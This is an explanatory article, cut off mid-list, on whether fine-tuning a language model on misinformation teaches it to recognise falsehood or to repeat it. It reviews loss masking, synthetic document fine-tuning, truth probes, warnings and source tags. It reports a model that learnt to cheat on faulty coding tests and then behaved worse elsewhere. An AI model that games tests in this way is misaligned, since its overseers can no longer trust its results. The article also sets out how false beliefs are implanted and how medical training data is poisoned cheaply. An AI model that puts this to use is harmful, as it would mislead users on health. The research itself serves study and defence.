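# Whether training on misinformation teaches a language model to recognise falsehood or to reproduce it

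## What a model is trained to do with a false text

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, much of it from the web. Some of that writing is misinformation, which is false or misleading content presented as true, whether or not the author meant to deceive. Most of it is not labelled as false. Sometimes developers deliberately add false claims with a warning or correction attached, hoping the model will learn to reject them.

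A developer with a few thousand fact-checked false claims about vaccines, diets, elections and similar topics can either keep them out of the training data or train on them. According to Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, a model that has never been trained on harmful or misleading material is worse at recognising it when a user supplies it. A developer who does train on the claims has to choose how to present them. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, recommend pairing each claim with a correction, a method they call model immunization. They also warn that training on too many false claims could teach the model to generate misinformation. Whether this happens depends partly on which words in each example the training procedure teaches the model to produce.

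### Fine-tuning and the next-token loss

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Software first cuts each text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At every position the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, based on all the tokens that came before. The training procedure then looks at the token that actually comes next and computes a penalty, the next-token loss:

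L = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | x_before t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, "x_before t" is all the earlier tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to x_t. The mask m_t is 1 for tokens that count towards the penalty and 0 for the rest. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, use a loss of this form to train chat assistants, setting m_t to 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for the user's.

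Take the sentence "Beetroot juice cures myopia", a false claim invented for this example (myopia is short-sightedness). After the words "Beetroot juice cures", a model might give "myopia" a probability of 0.01, for which the formula gives a penalty of about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce this penalty, which is about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.1 at 0.9. Because the probabilities at each position add up to one, raising the probability of "myopia" lowers that of other continuations, such as "nothing".

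The loss calculation contains no term for whether beetroot juice cures anything. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text, statements carry no true-or-false labels and the model is trained only on positive examples of fluent language. Fine-tuning with the same loss doesn't account for truth either. A developer who wants a claim's falsity to affect training has to include a label in the tokens. A label is any mark in the training data that identifies a text as false or unreliable, such as a tag, a warning, a class name or a correction.

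Setting m_t to 0 for chosen tokens is called loss masking. It removes a token's own term from the sum, but the token stays in the text, and the model still uses it to predict later tokens. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues base their method on this difference between predicting a token and using it as context. They argue that ordinary next-token training links the ability to understand a passage to the ability to generate it. Masking the passage weakens that link, because the model's internal representation of a masked word then changes only in ways that help to predict later, unmasked words.

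Masking a false sentence excludes its tokens from the loss, so the model is not penalised whether it finds them likely or unlikely. Actively discouraging the sentence requires another term, which plain fine-tuning lacks. The same researchers describe one, the unlikelihood loss, which replaces the usual penalty on unwanted tokens with −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the token. This penalty is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 and close to zero when p is 0.01.

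The prompt can also be given partial weight in the loss. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) gives the prompt and the response separate weights from 0 to 1. The conventional loss for chat assistants gives the prompt a weight of 0 and the response a weight of 1, while continued pretraining weights both equally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that prompts are usually left out because an assistant should learn to respond to them, and including them in the loss can lead the model to memorise them instead. If the prompts contain false health claims, the model could memorise those claims.

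### One false claim in four formats

The beetroot claim might appear in a 400-token article with a headline, an invented eye specialist and an invented success rate. The developer can turn this article into a training example in at least four ways.

| Format | Content of the example | Tokens that count in the loss | Prediction that training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare article | The article alone | Every token of the article | The false article itself |
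| Article with a warning | The article, with a notice before or after it that it is false | Every token of the article, and the notice unless the developer masks it | The false article, plus the notice if unmasked |
| Article with a class name | The article, then the single word "false" | Only the word "false" | The verdict on the article |
| Claim with a correction | A user's message repeating the claim, then the assistant's correction | Only the assistant's reply | A reply that rejects the claim |

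When a model is trained on the bare article, its loss falls as it better predicts the headline, the specialist's name, the success rate and the cure, and equally as it better predicts the grammar and any true sentence in between. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) train on documents of this type using synthetic document fine-tuning, in which many machine-written documents all treat a chosen claim as true. They place a short tag before each document and leave only the tag out of the loss, so the model is still trained to predict every word of the document.

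When a warning is added, the loss still includes the false article. With a 20-token warning, 400 of the 420 terms train the model to write the article. The warning's position matters because the model predicts each token only from earlier ones. If the warning comes after the article, the article's 400 terms are the same as in the bare format. If it comes first, training raises the probability of the article given a warning that the article is false.

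Developers often mask the notice as well, which leaves all 400 terms in place. An early case is *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023), a method for training on good and bad answers together. A phrase such as "a bad answer is" introduces the poor answer, and the mask covers the phrase but leaves the poor answer in the loss. Similarly, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes masking a special marker token so that the model learns to condition on the marker without learning to predict it. If the notice on the beetroot article is masked, the model practises predicting what follows a warning but not giving one. Training a model to give warnings would require masking the article and training on the notice.

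The class-name format comes close to that. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026), the prompt contains a news article and asks for a one-word answer, "fake" or "real". The training procedure converts the model's scores for those two words into two probabilities and computes the loss from them alone, so the article's 400 tokens don't contribute to it. Without the mask, 400 of the 401 loss terms would train the model to write the article and one would train it to give the verdict. The developer in this example also needs some true articles, because if every training article is false, a model can lower the loss just as well by answering "false" to everything.

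In the fourth format, a user writes that beetroot juice is said to cure myopia and asks how much to drink. The assistant replies that the juice does not cure myopia, which usually comes from an eyeball that is slightly too long, and that glasses or contact lenses correct the blurred vision. Only the reply counts in training, so Raza and colleagues describe their method as training a response rather than a true-or-false classification.

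They also write that the training objective "penalizes" the model for reproducing or endorsing the false claim. The plain masked loss does this only indirectly. The user's message has a mask of 0, so the loss has no term for the claim there. Training raises the probability of the correction after such a message, which lowers the probability of an opening like "Yes, two glasses a day" at that position. This works against endorsement in replies to similar messages, but it doesn't directly train the model's response to a different request, such as one for a beetroot juice advertisement. Corrections also tend to repeat what they deny, so the trained tokens of the reply include "beetroot juice", "cure" and "myopia" along with "does not".

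The format in which a developer stores training examples can change which text the model learns to produce. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documents a training tool that, by default, computes the loss only on the completion when an example is stored as a prompt and a completion. If the same conversation is stored as a list of chat messages, the tool computes the loss on everything, including the user's words, unless the developer turns on an option to train only on the assistant's replies. A developer who overlooks this could train the model on a user's false claims as well as the corrections. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes a similar setting for a commercial service, a "weight" of 0 or 1 that controls whether the model is trained on a particular message.

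The phrase "training on labelled misinformation" covers tasks that have little in common. It may mean training a model to write a false article after a warning, to classify the article, or to answer a user who believes it. Raza and colleagues make clear labelling a condition of their method, because without it the model could absorb the false claims as knowledge. The mask is a separate condition, because a model can be trained to reproduce a falsehood word for word even when the label is clear.

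### Four possible results

The loss determines which predictions training rewards on the examples in the dataset, but the model's behaviour on other prompts could change in at least four different ways.

The model may come to believe the claim, meaning that it answers and acts as if the claim were true. This use of "believe" implies nothing about inner experience. For example, the model recommends beetroot juice when asked how to treat myopia, and includes a recipe when asked to write a leaflet for an optician. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) use the word in nearly the same way in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, where a model believes a fact when it "behaves as if it does".

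*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) acknowledges a dispute over whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) grants that models may not have beliefs as people do, but defends the term as a useful way to understand and talk about their behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) propose testing whether the term is useful by inferring a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and checking whether it lets an observer predict the model's responses to new prompts.

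Repeating a false claim is not enough to show that a model believes it. A model might complete "Beetroot juice cures" with "myopia" and, two questions later, advise a short-sighted user to buy glasses. *The MASK Benchmark* checks whether answers stay consistent across related questions. Slocum and colleagues set a more demanding standard with three parts. The model should use the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it, such as estimating how many pairs of glasses a beetroot-growing region buys. It should maintain the claim when a user argues against it or when given longer to reason. Its internal activity on the claim should also resemble its activity on true statements. The third part does not measure behaviour, so it is best treated as supporting evidence for belief in the working sense. Studies often summarise the behavioural results as a belief rate, the share of test answers in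 which the model treats the claim as true. These rates are hard to compare directly because the questions and grading differ between studies.

A second possible result is that the model writes new false text in the same style. Asked for a health column, it might produce an article about celery and hearing loss that cites an unnamed expert and a nonexistent study, even though the claim about celery was never in its training data. Raza and colleagues hold that models pick up "how misinformation sounds", including hedges such as "some people say", fabricated citations and questions with false premises.

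The training may also affect behaviour beyond health and fake articles. A model that has practised false medical claims might start to give misleading answers about tax or car repair. Sutradhar and Roger mention earlier work in which fine-tuning on narrow material shifted behaviour far from what the training covered. Such a model would have become more likely to mislead in general, which is different from believing the beetroot claim or learning to write tabloid health columns.

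The developer hopes the model will recognise the beetroot claim as false and decline to build on it, and will do the same with false claims that were absent from training. The model should still accept true claims that sound surprising, because if it rejects those too, it has only learnt to object.

Several of these results can occur in one model. It might reject the beetroot claim when asked, but still write a convincing beetroot advertisement on request. Raza and colleagues give a similar case, a model that correctly answers that the earth is round but produces flat-earth material when a user asks for arguments. Another model could treat the beetroot claim as true and yet have become better at spotting vaccine hoaxes. A developer who tests only how well the model classifies articles would miss both problems.

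## How unlabelled false documents become beliefs

A model trained on unlabelled false articles gets better at predicting those articles. Slocum and colleagues tested whether it also starts to answer questions and act as if the articles were true. They wanted to produce false beliefs because safety researchers can learn from a model that is wrong about its situation. They refined their method until it worked well, so their results show what unlabelled falsehoods can do under favourable conditions, when thousands of documents agree.

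### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including the claim's history, evidence and consequences. One such claim is that financial traders unconsciously place their orders at prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. Its description includes an invented discoverer, an analysis of 14 million trades and brain scans from Stanford. Such detail makes a claim easier to believe and answers questions that a single sentence would leave open. For example, a reader might expect the length of the year to change if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, and the description can explain why it does not.

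A language model then lists types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It generates ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them once. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or roughly 20 million tokens about one claim, for about US$80.

The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put the short masked tag in front of each synthetic document. Without these two measures, the trained models tended to raise the claim where it didn't belong. For example, an answer about choosing a career in healthcare policy brought up a drug for motor neurone disease from the training documents. The tag gives the model a cue for writing about the claim, which makes it less likely to do so elsewhere. Even with both measures, the models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

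Most experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. The researchers trained a separate copy for each of 24 false claims, adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They compared this training with two other ways of introducing a claim. One was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 written by another model. The other was mechanistic editing, which changes a stored association directly in the weights without training on documents.

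### Four classes of claim

Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims by how strongly the model's existing knowledge contradicted them. For recent events, the dividing line is the knowledge cutoff, the date when the model's original training data ends.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What the model already had to contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing |
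| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of the event, but no basic knowledge of the world |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The beetroot claim would fall somewhere between subtle and egregious, since it sounds like ordinary health advice but conflicts with what causes short-sightedness.

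Before any fine-tuning, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. That probability predicted belief in the false claim after training with an r² near 0.6 on most tests, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor.

### Using the claim in other tasks

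One of the 24 claims was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F (about 230 °C), when the usual temperature is 350 °F (about 175 °C). To check that a model did more than repeat the number, the researchers set three kinds of task in which it mattered but the question did not mention it:

- In practical tasks, the model had to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a recipe.
- Questions about consequences covered matters such as safety rules for hot equipment in commercial kitchens.
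- Rough numerical estimates involved several steps of reasoning, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out.

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded answers it found ambiguous from the belief rate. In a separate test of direct questions about events after the cutoff, the fine-tuned models declined to answer about 20% of the time and the original model about 50%. The researchers excluded those refusals too. A high belief rate therefore describes only the answers that fitted one claim or the other.

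The fine-tuned models had high belief rates in all but the egregious class, even though they had trained on documents and the tests used chat requests. When asked to estimate tuition income from graduate courses that combine psychology and finance, the model trained on the Fibonacci claim cited the invented brain scans as a reason universities had set up such courses. Direct questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean produced the same belief as questions in English, although every training document was in English.

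Mechanistic editing mostly failed these tests, but the persuasive prompt did well. A model can evidently apply a false claim across many tasks just because its instructions contain it, so the researchers had to challenge the claim to tell whether the model believed it.

### Scrutiny, argument and longer reasoning

In one test, the system prompt included the statement "You were just finetuned on something false" and an instruction to answer from common sense and first principles. One example was an August 2022 vote in which Kansans rejected an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution. The training documents reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the fine-tuned model still answered that it had passed. The original model, given the false account only in a prompt, answered that voters had rejected the amendment.

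Two further tests had similar results. The researchers asked models to find the errors in a passage based on the false claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. In most classes the fine-tuned models missed the error and kept defending the claim, often citing details from the invented world. Prompted models often gave up the claim.

Models believed the egregious claims less firmly, and whether they appeared to believe them at all depended on the question. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Belief in egregious claims was also low when the model read the full false and true descriptions and chose between them.

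Slocum and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning reduces a model's belief in a false claim, since it could let the model detect conflicts with other things it has learned. They used Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before answering, and six claims from the three classes other than events after the cutoff. They lengthened the reasoning in four ways, including asking for up to 30 steps and forcing an exact number of reasoning tokens, and told the model to look for contradictions. None of the four methods consistently reduced belief.

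In its reasoning on the cake claim, for example, the model identified 350 °F as common advice, compared it with 450 °F and chose 450 °F. Across the claims, it switched between the true and false answers while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it switched, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. The researchers suggest that current training for reasoning does not reward models for questioning their firmly held beliefs. They stopped at 1,200 reasoning tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that, so the result may not apply to models that can use much longer reasoning productively.

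Larger models were no more resistant. Across model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief stayed level or rose with size.

Showing the models a document that contradicted the claim had more effect than arguing against it. When a simulated web search returned the true description, the fine-tuned models gave up the claim much more often. However, the original model also moved far towards the falsehood when the search returned the false description. The drop in belief may therefore reflect how readily models follow search results more than how weakly they held the claim. Still, it suggests that a model with a false belief could often answer correctly if given a reliable source.

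### What truth probes can detect

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations to separate true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues used logistic regression, which has the form

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means finding values of w and b that give true statements a high p and false ones a low p. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a statement's activations lie along it.

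The researchers trained the standard probe on 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers, then checked that it worked on other sets of simple statements before applying it to the implanted claims. They counted an implanted belief as a success only when the probe classified the false statement as true and the corresponding true statement as false. The fine-tuned models had high success rates for most classes of claim, except the most egregious.

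The prompted models also did well on the standard probe, although many of them had dropped the claim under pressure. Passing the probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief. The activations may look the same whether a model has absorbed a claim or is only following a prompt that contains it.

The second kind, the adversarial probe, was designed to find any direction that exposed the implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false and 20 true claims, and added 20 facts it had not been trained on, for a total of 60 subjects. They trained the probe on 59 subjects, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the remaining one. The probe would miss a false claim only if the direction that exposed the other falsehoods did not expose that one.

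Most of the implanted claims failed to escape detection. The exceptions were all of the claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it, probably because the model had learnt little or nothing that contradicted them. It could learn a report about Indonesia and BRICS as it would any other news. But a claim about Roman concrete or gravity conflicts with chemistry or physics learnt from many other texts, and some sign of that conflict may remain in the activations.

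The probe may also have detected something other than disbelief. The researchers examined it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret. Some of the features the probe relied on were related to hypothetical situations and others to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages did, which could have helped the probe identify the false claims. The researchers tried to limit this problem with the 20 implanted true claims, which came from similar documents but had to be classified as true. Without them, the probe detected more of the false claims about events before the cutoff, but it still missed some of those and all of the false claims about later events.

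Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of a model into the words those activations make more likely. They counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" in the lens's output while the model wrote text based on a claim. For comparison with their own method, they trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B by ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. These models showed signs of treating other false claims as false, but not the claim they had trained on.

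This suggests that the damage was limited to one claim, but another of their tests points to a wider effect. The researchers asked whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional entities was real. Some of the fictional ones were famous, such as Hogwarts, and others were newly invented, such as a mineral called orrenite. They measured separation as the average probability of "real" for the real entities minus the average for the fictional ones, so 1 meant perfect separation and 0 meant none. Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning reduced this separation, but accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within the margin of noise. Standard tests can therefore miss a partial loss of a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones.

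### Belief or a convincing performance

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that fine-tuning on synthetic documents doesn't remove the difficulty of finding out what a model believes. Researchers have to check an implanted belief with the same tests they use for any other belief, and the model could still be playing a role or responding to features of the context.

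Slocum and colleagues tested one simple kind of role-play by giving the original model the false description and telling it to pretend that the description was true. It answered direct questions much as a model that believed the description would, but its belief rate fell when they told it to examine its own reasoning. In situations where the false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model gave up subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff much more often than the fine-tuned models did. A general willingness to play along would not explain why the fine-tuned models kept giving a harmful answer.

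Work on what happens when training continues gives stronger evidence of a limit. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked) as acceptable because it helps developers find and repair those flaws. The model then passed behavioural tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues by expressing this view when asked directly, applying it in related tasks and defending it in debate.

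The researchers then trained the model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, where it learnt to cheat. Earlier work had found that models which learn to cheat this way can start to behave badly in other situations, and that telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable can prevent this spread. If the documents had taught the model that cheating was acceptable, they should have prevented the spread too.

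Instead, the models trained on the documents behaved worse. Their average scores for harmful behaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for models that had learnt to cheat without being trained on the documents. The ranges don't overlap, and the probability of a separation this clear arising by chance is 0.008. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between cheating and bad conduct. In a separate experiment, documents that created a new link, between reward hacking and particular ethical views, did influence later training as intended.

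They studied a judgement about conduct, while Slocum and colleagues studied isolated factual claims, so the result may not apply to a false belief about cakes or concrete. Still, it is consistent with the finding that training implanted egregious claims only weakly. In both cases the documents had to overcome something the model had learnt from a lot of earlier text, and the model's answers only partly showed whether they had.

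### What makes a false claim take hold

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to find out which features affected belief. They began with a deliberately poor set that contradicted the description in places, referred to the claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". Rewriting the documents to agree with the description and stating the claim more directly each increased belief substantially, while making the documents look more realistic had much less effect.

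The apparent credibility of the sources made little difference either. Belief was about the same when the researchers replaced the invented people and institutions with famous real ones, used believable invented names, or removed all names and affiliations. Replacing technical language with everyday wording did lower belief on some tests, especially the one in which the model compares two detailed technical descriptions. That rewrite also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

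These results differ from earlier research suggesting that models learn to give more weight to sources that seem reliable. The experiment's design may explain part of the difference, because every synthetic document supported the same claim and nothing in them required the model to favour good sources over bad ones. Credibility could matter more on the open web, where a health agency and an anonymous blog may contradict each other. Still, the experiment shows that a model can adopt a claim that no reputable source supports.

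Models applied a claim more widely when the training documents were more varied. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed the number of different instructions used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks that required them to apply the claim indirectly. This implies that thousands of near-copies of one hoax might teach a model to repeat it, but a hoax that also appears in recipes, news reports and textbooks is more likely to affect the model's advice.

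Models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. Belief in egregious claims kept increasing with more documents. For the more plausible claims, repeating a small set of documents many times worked about as well as using a large set once. But for one egregious claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, reduced the belief rate on open questions from 80% to 50%.

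In one variation, the researchers replaced the documents with conversations in which an assistant gave the false information. Training on both sides of the conversation worked as well as training on documents. Masking the user's messages from the loss, as developers usually do, produced weaker belief, so the model had evidently learnt from the user's words too when they were included.

### A trace of misinformation in pretraining

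In synthetic document fine-tuning, half of the documents in the mix support a single falsehood. Misinformation gathered from the web makes up a far smaller share of the training data. Alber, Yang and colleagues studied the effect of this smaller share in medicine in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency, they simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann, whose team did the work, told NYU Langone that language models rely heavily on unverified training data.

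Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. An attacker would not need access to the model.

The quoted figure could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If a model originally gave harmful answers to 10 prompts in 100, a relative increase would raise that to about 10.5, and a percentage-point increase would raise it to about 15. Either would matter in a widely used medical assistant.

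*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the models gave the harmful answers in response to adversarial prompts, and that their scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The scores could have stayed the same because a benchmark covers many subjects, so a shift on one subject may affect few or none of its questions. Benchmarks also usually provide a fixed set of answers to choose from, so they don't show what a model writes when a user asks for free text about vaccines.

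The size of the dose probably doesn't fully explain this, because benchmarks can also miss a concentrated dose. The single-claim models that Sutradhar and Roger trained kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who relied on those scores would have seen little sign of a problem. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark performance cannot be the main evidence that a medical model is safe, and recommends testing the model directly with misinformation.

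Alber, Yang and colleagues also developed a filter to catch harmful answers after the model has written them. It compares each answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the filter found 91.9% of the harmful answers, and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Because the database is separate from the model, the filter can work even when training has changed which claims the model treats as true.

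The two amounts of false text are fairly close in absolute size, though not as percentages of the data. The vaccine articles came to 2,000 documents and 1 million tokens, the lower end of the range in which Slocum and colleagues saw belief begin to appear. The difference is in the surrounding data. In the fine-tuning experiments, the false documents made up a share of the data roughly 50,000 times as large, and all of them supported one claim. The vaccine articles were mixed with 100 billion tokens of other text, some of which may have contradicted them.

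The studies also measured different outcomes. Slocum and colleagues tested for belief in one claim at a time. The rise in harmful answers in the medical study could come from belief in false claims about vaccines, or from a greater tendency to continue a misleading prompt in the style of the planted articles. The medical result is good evidence that a small amount of unlabelled misinformation can make a model's output more harmful, but weaker evidence that it can produce the kind of belief that survived argument and longer reasoning in the fine-tuning experiments.

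## Whether a label changes what is learnt

A developer who wants to train on false documents without spreading their claims might put a warning on each one. The beetroot article, for example, would open with a notice that its claims are false. A human reader would then treat the article with suspicion, but nothing in the training procedure makes a model do the same. Training rewards good predictions of the text, so the warning's effect depends largely on whether it helps the model predict the text.

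### What the loss leaves open

Let w be the warning and x the article. If the warning comes first, the penalty for the whole document is

L = −log p(w) − log p(x | w)

where p(x | w) is the probability the model gives to the article when the warning precedes it. Suppose that every document containing the beetroot claim carries the warning. Training then raises p(x | w), but no document shows the model what to write about beetroot juice and myopia without a warning. A user's question will not have a warning in front of it.

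Two models could have the same loss on these training documents even if one gives the beetroot cure only after a warning and contradicts it everywhere else, while the other gives it in every context. Which one the developer gets depends on how far training in one context carries over to others. Some carry-over is likely because the model uses many of the same weights to process "beetroot juice" with or without a warning.

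The warning also contributes little to the loss directly. A 20-token warning on a 500-token article makes up about 4% of the trained tokens. If every document uses the same wording, the model soon predicts the warning almost perfectly, and the warning's share of the loss falls further. A short warning could still have a large effect by changing how the model predicts the 500 tokens after it. But once a headline has announced a cure for myopia, the warning does little to help predict the next sentence.

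This would change if only some of the articles were labelled. Suppose half carry the warning and answer the headline "Does beetroot juice cure myopia?" with "Yes", while the other half have no warning and answer "No". A model that ignores the warning can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69 at that word. A model that uses the warning can bring the loss close to zero. If every article carries the warning and answers "Yes", both models can bring the loss close to zero, so using the warning does not lower it.

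Contrasting examples of a single claim would still teach the model very little about warnings in general. The model might treat the notice only as a code word for articles about beetroot. To learn that the notice means "false", it would probably need examples on many subjects, along with other text showing that the labelled claims are wrong.

### Warnings on synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues tested warnings directly by putting one of two notices at the top of every synthetic document they had used to implant false beliefs. The shorter notice stated that the document was synthetic and was intended to make a model believe something false. The longer one also summarised the false account and identified the parts that were untrue.

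Both notices reduced belief in egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A more conspicuous notice, which described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective. The researchers also put warnings in conversations and trained on both the user's and the assistant's words. A warning in the user's message worked slightly better than one in the assistant's reply, but neither affected belief in the more plausible claims.

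When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warnings and identified the content as false. The original model also rated most of the synthetic documents without warnings as highly artificial, yet it adopted their claims when trained on them. Teaching a model about synthetic document fine-tuning before training it on the false documents, using 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the technique, did not reduce its belief in the claims.

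The argument about contrast may explain why the egregious claims were an exception. The model had already read much unlabelled text in which gravity follows an inverse square law, so it had strong evidence about what to write when there was no warning, whereas everything it had read about Indonesia leaving the BRICS application process in January 2025 came with warnings. However, the egregious claims were also the hardest to implant without a warning, so the warnings may only have needed to counteract a weaker belief.

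### Reading a negation and learning from it

Language models make mistakes with negation when they read. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models 648 pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in a word such as "not". One negated prompt was "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models scored the correct next word above an incorrect alternative on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. They produced completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

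In the same models, adding "not" raised the score of the word that was correct under negation, relative to the score of the alternative, in 95% to 98% of the pairs. The increase was often too small to change the answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers. Attention carries information from one position in a text to another, and in those layers it promoted words that commonly go with the negated term. When they blocked most of this transfer of information from a chosen layer onwards, the best accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%.

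They also found two ways in which the models they examined most closely, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, process negation correctly. The models suppress the negated idea, and they also build a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid". The second mechanism contributes more. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) adds that when a prompt is negated, the attention heads (separate units within the attention mechanism) that support the original answer attend less to the answer words.

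Models can also give too little weight to a label in a prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a predicted answer and the predictor's stated reliability. They moved towards the predicted answer even when the stated reliability was 25%, which is no better than guessing among four options, and even when it was 0%, which should have ruled that answer out. They also moved further towards it when the stated reliability was 1% than when it was 5%.

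These experiments are about text in the model's context. In fine-tuning, the warning has to affect how the weights change, because the user who later asks about beetroot juice does not repeat it. Better reading might not help much with that, since Slocum and colleagues' models could already read the warnings correctly and still came to believe the claims.

### Instructions to pretend

One of Slocum and colleagues' labels did prevent belief. They trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt gave the false account, called it false, and told the model to pretend that it was true. The assistant's replies in these conversations followed the false account. When the researchers tested the model without the system prompt, it no longer believed claims of any class.

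The conversations prevented belief in every class of claim, but a similar instruction at the top of documents did not. It did prevent belief in the egregious claims, and it substantially reduced belief on the test that compares the true and false accounts.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the model play a role, and that training changes how it plays that role without changing its usual answers. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt includes an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, relies on a related idea.

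A simpler explanation may be that the model had little to learn. The original model could already answer much as a believer would when told to pretend, so with the false account in the prompt it could predict many of the training replies from the start. The loss would then be small, and training would change the weights little. This can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the false account and barely reduced belief in plausible claims. The instruction to pretend and the chat format probably also contributed.

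A small set of informal fine-tuning runs, not peer-reviewed, compared other kinds of framing. The experimenter reported that simply stating that the document was false had little effect on the model's belief in the claim. Belief fell much more when the text attributed the document to a known fiction author or had a credible expert call the claim false, even though the notices were about the same length. But the runs tested only one claim, and the experimenter later said most of the difference came from phrasing and from the model learning to disbelieve that particular claim, since any mention of its subject seemed to have a large effect. The runs are therefore very weak evidence that fictional framing or expert denial would work on other claims.

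### Learning which source to trust

A label might work better if the model first learns from experience what the label implies. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this using random six-character strings as tags. The tags had no meaning before training, so any difference in how the model treated two of them had to come from the fine-tuning.

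The training data concerned 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each. The researchers replaced most of the names with random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. In the first stage, they trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two kinds of text:

- Definitions linked an alias to a person, with one of two tags in front.
- Questions and answers gave facts about the person behind the alias, for example that xyz was a queen.

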